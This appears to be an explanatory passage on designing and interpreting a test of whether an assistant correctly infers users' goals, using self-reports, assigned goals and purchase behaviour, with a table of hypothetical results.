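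For the main test, the company picks 1,000 sessions at random. The assistant records its inference without showing it to the user. Before any reply appears, the user answers an open question about what they are trying to do, then picks the closest option from a list. A random group of other users gets no question, so the company can see whether asking changes how people use the assistant. Asking some participants again later gives a rough noise ceiling. If the company also wants users to approve or reject the inferences, it can run a separate test that includes some deliberately false ones.

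For the assigned-goal subset, 200 volunteers each receive a card with one of four goals, with 50 volunteers per goal. One goal is to claim a refund for a delay that never happened, which few real users would admit to. Volunteers put the goal into their own words before they start, and independent readers say which goals would fit each message. The company reports a case separately if several goals would fit.

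The behavioural check uses another 800 sessions, in which the assistant predicts whether the user will buy a ticket within an hour. A random half of these users get an answer to their question but no suggestion to buy, which should do them little harm. The company grades the predictions for this half and records whether tickets were available.

The results might look like this, if 150 people decline to answer the question about their goal and every assigned message turns out to fit only one goal:

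| Reference answer | Cases | Assistant correct | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report before the reply | 850 | 74% | 52% |
| Assigned goal | 200 | 61% | 25% |
| Purchase within an hour, with no suggestion | 400 | 83% | 80% |

The average of the three scores, 73 per cent, does not measure the assistant's success at any particular task. The highest score is the least impressive, because always predicting "no purchase" scores only three points lower, and that difference could be due to chance. The self-report score is good evidence that the assistant can identify goals users are willing to state, though the 150 who declined may have had goals that were harder to identify. The 61 per cent score needs to be broken down by goal. If the assistant was right about 40 of the 50 volunteers with each honest goal but only 2 of the 50 making a false claim, the company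 should not use it to detect fraud.

Outside annotators are still useful for finding out what the assistant has learned. The company could have them label 200 of the self-report sessions and look only at those where their label differs from the user's. Suppose there are 50 of these, and the assistant agrees with the annotators in 33, with the user in 12 and with neither in 5. It would then be making many of the same mistakes as a stranger reading the message, and training it on more labels from annotators would probably make this worse.
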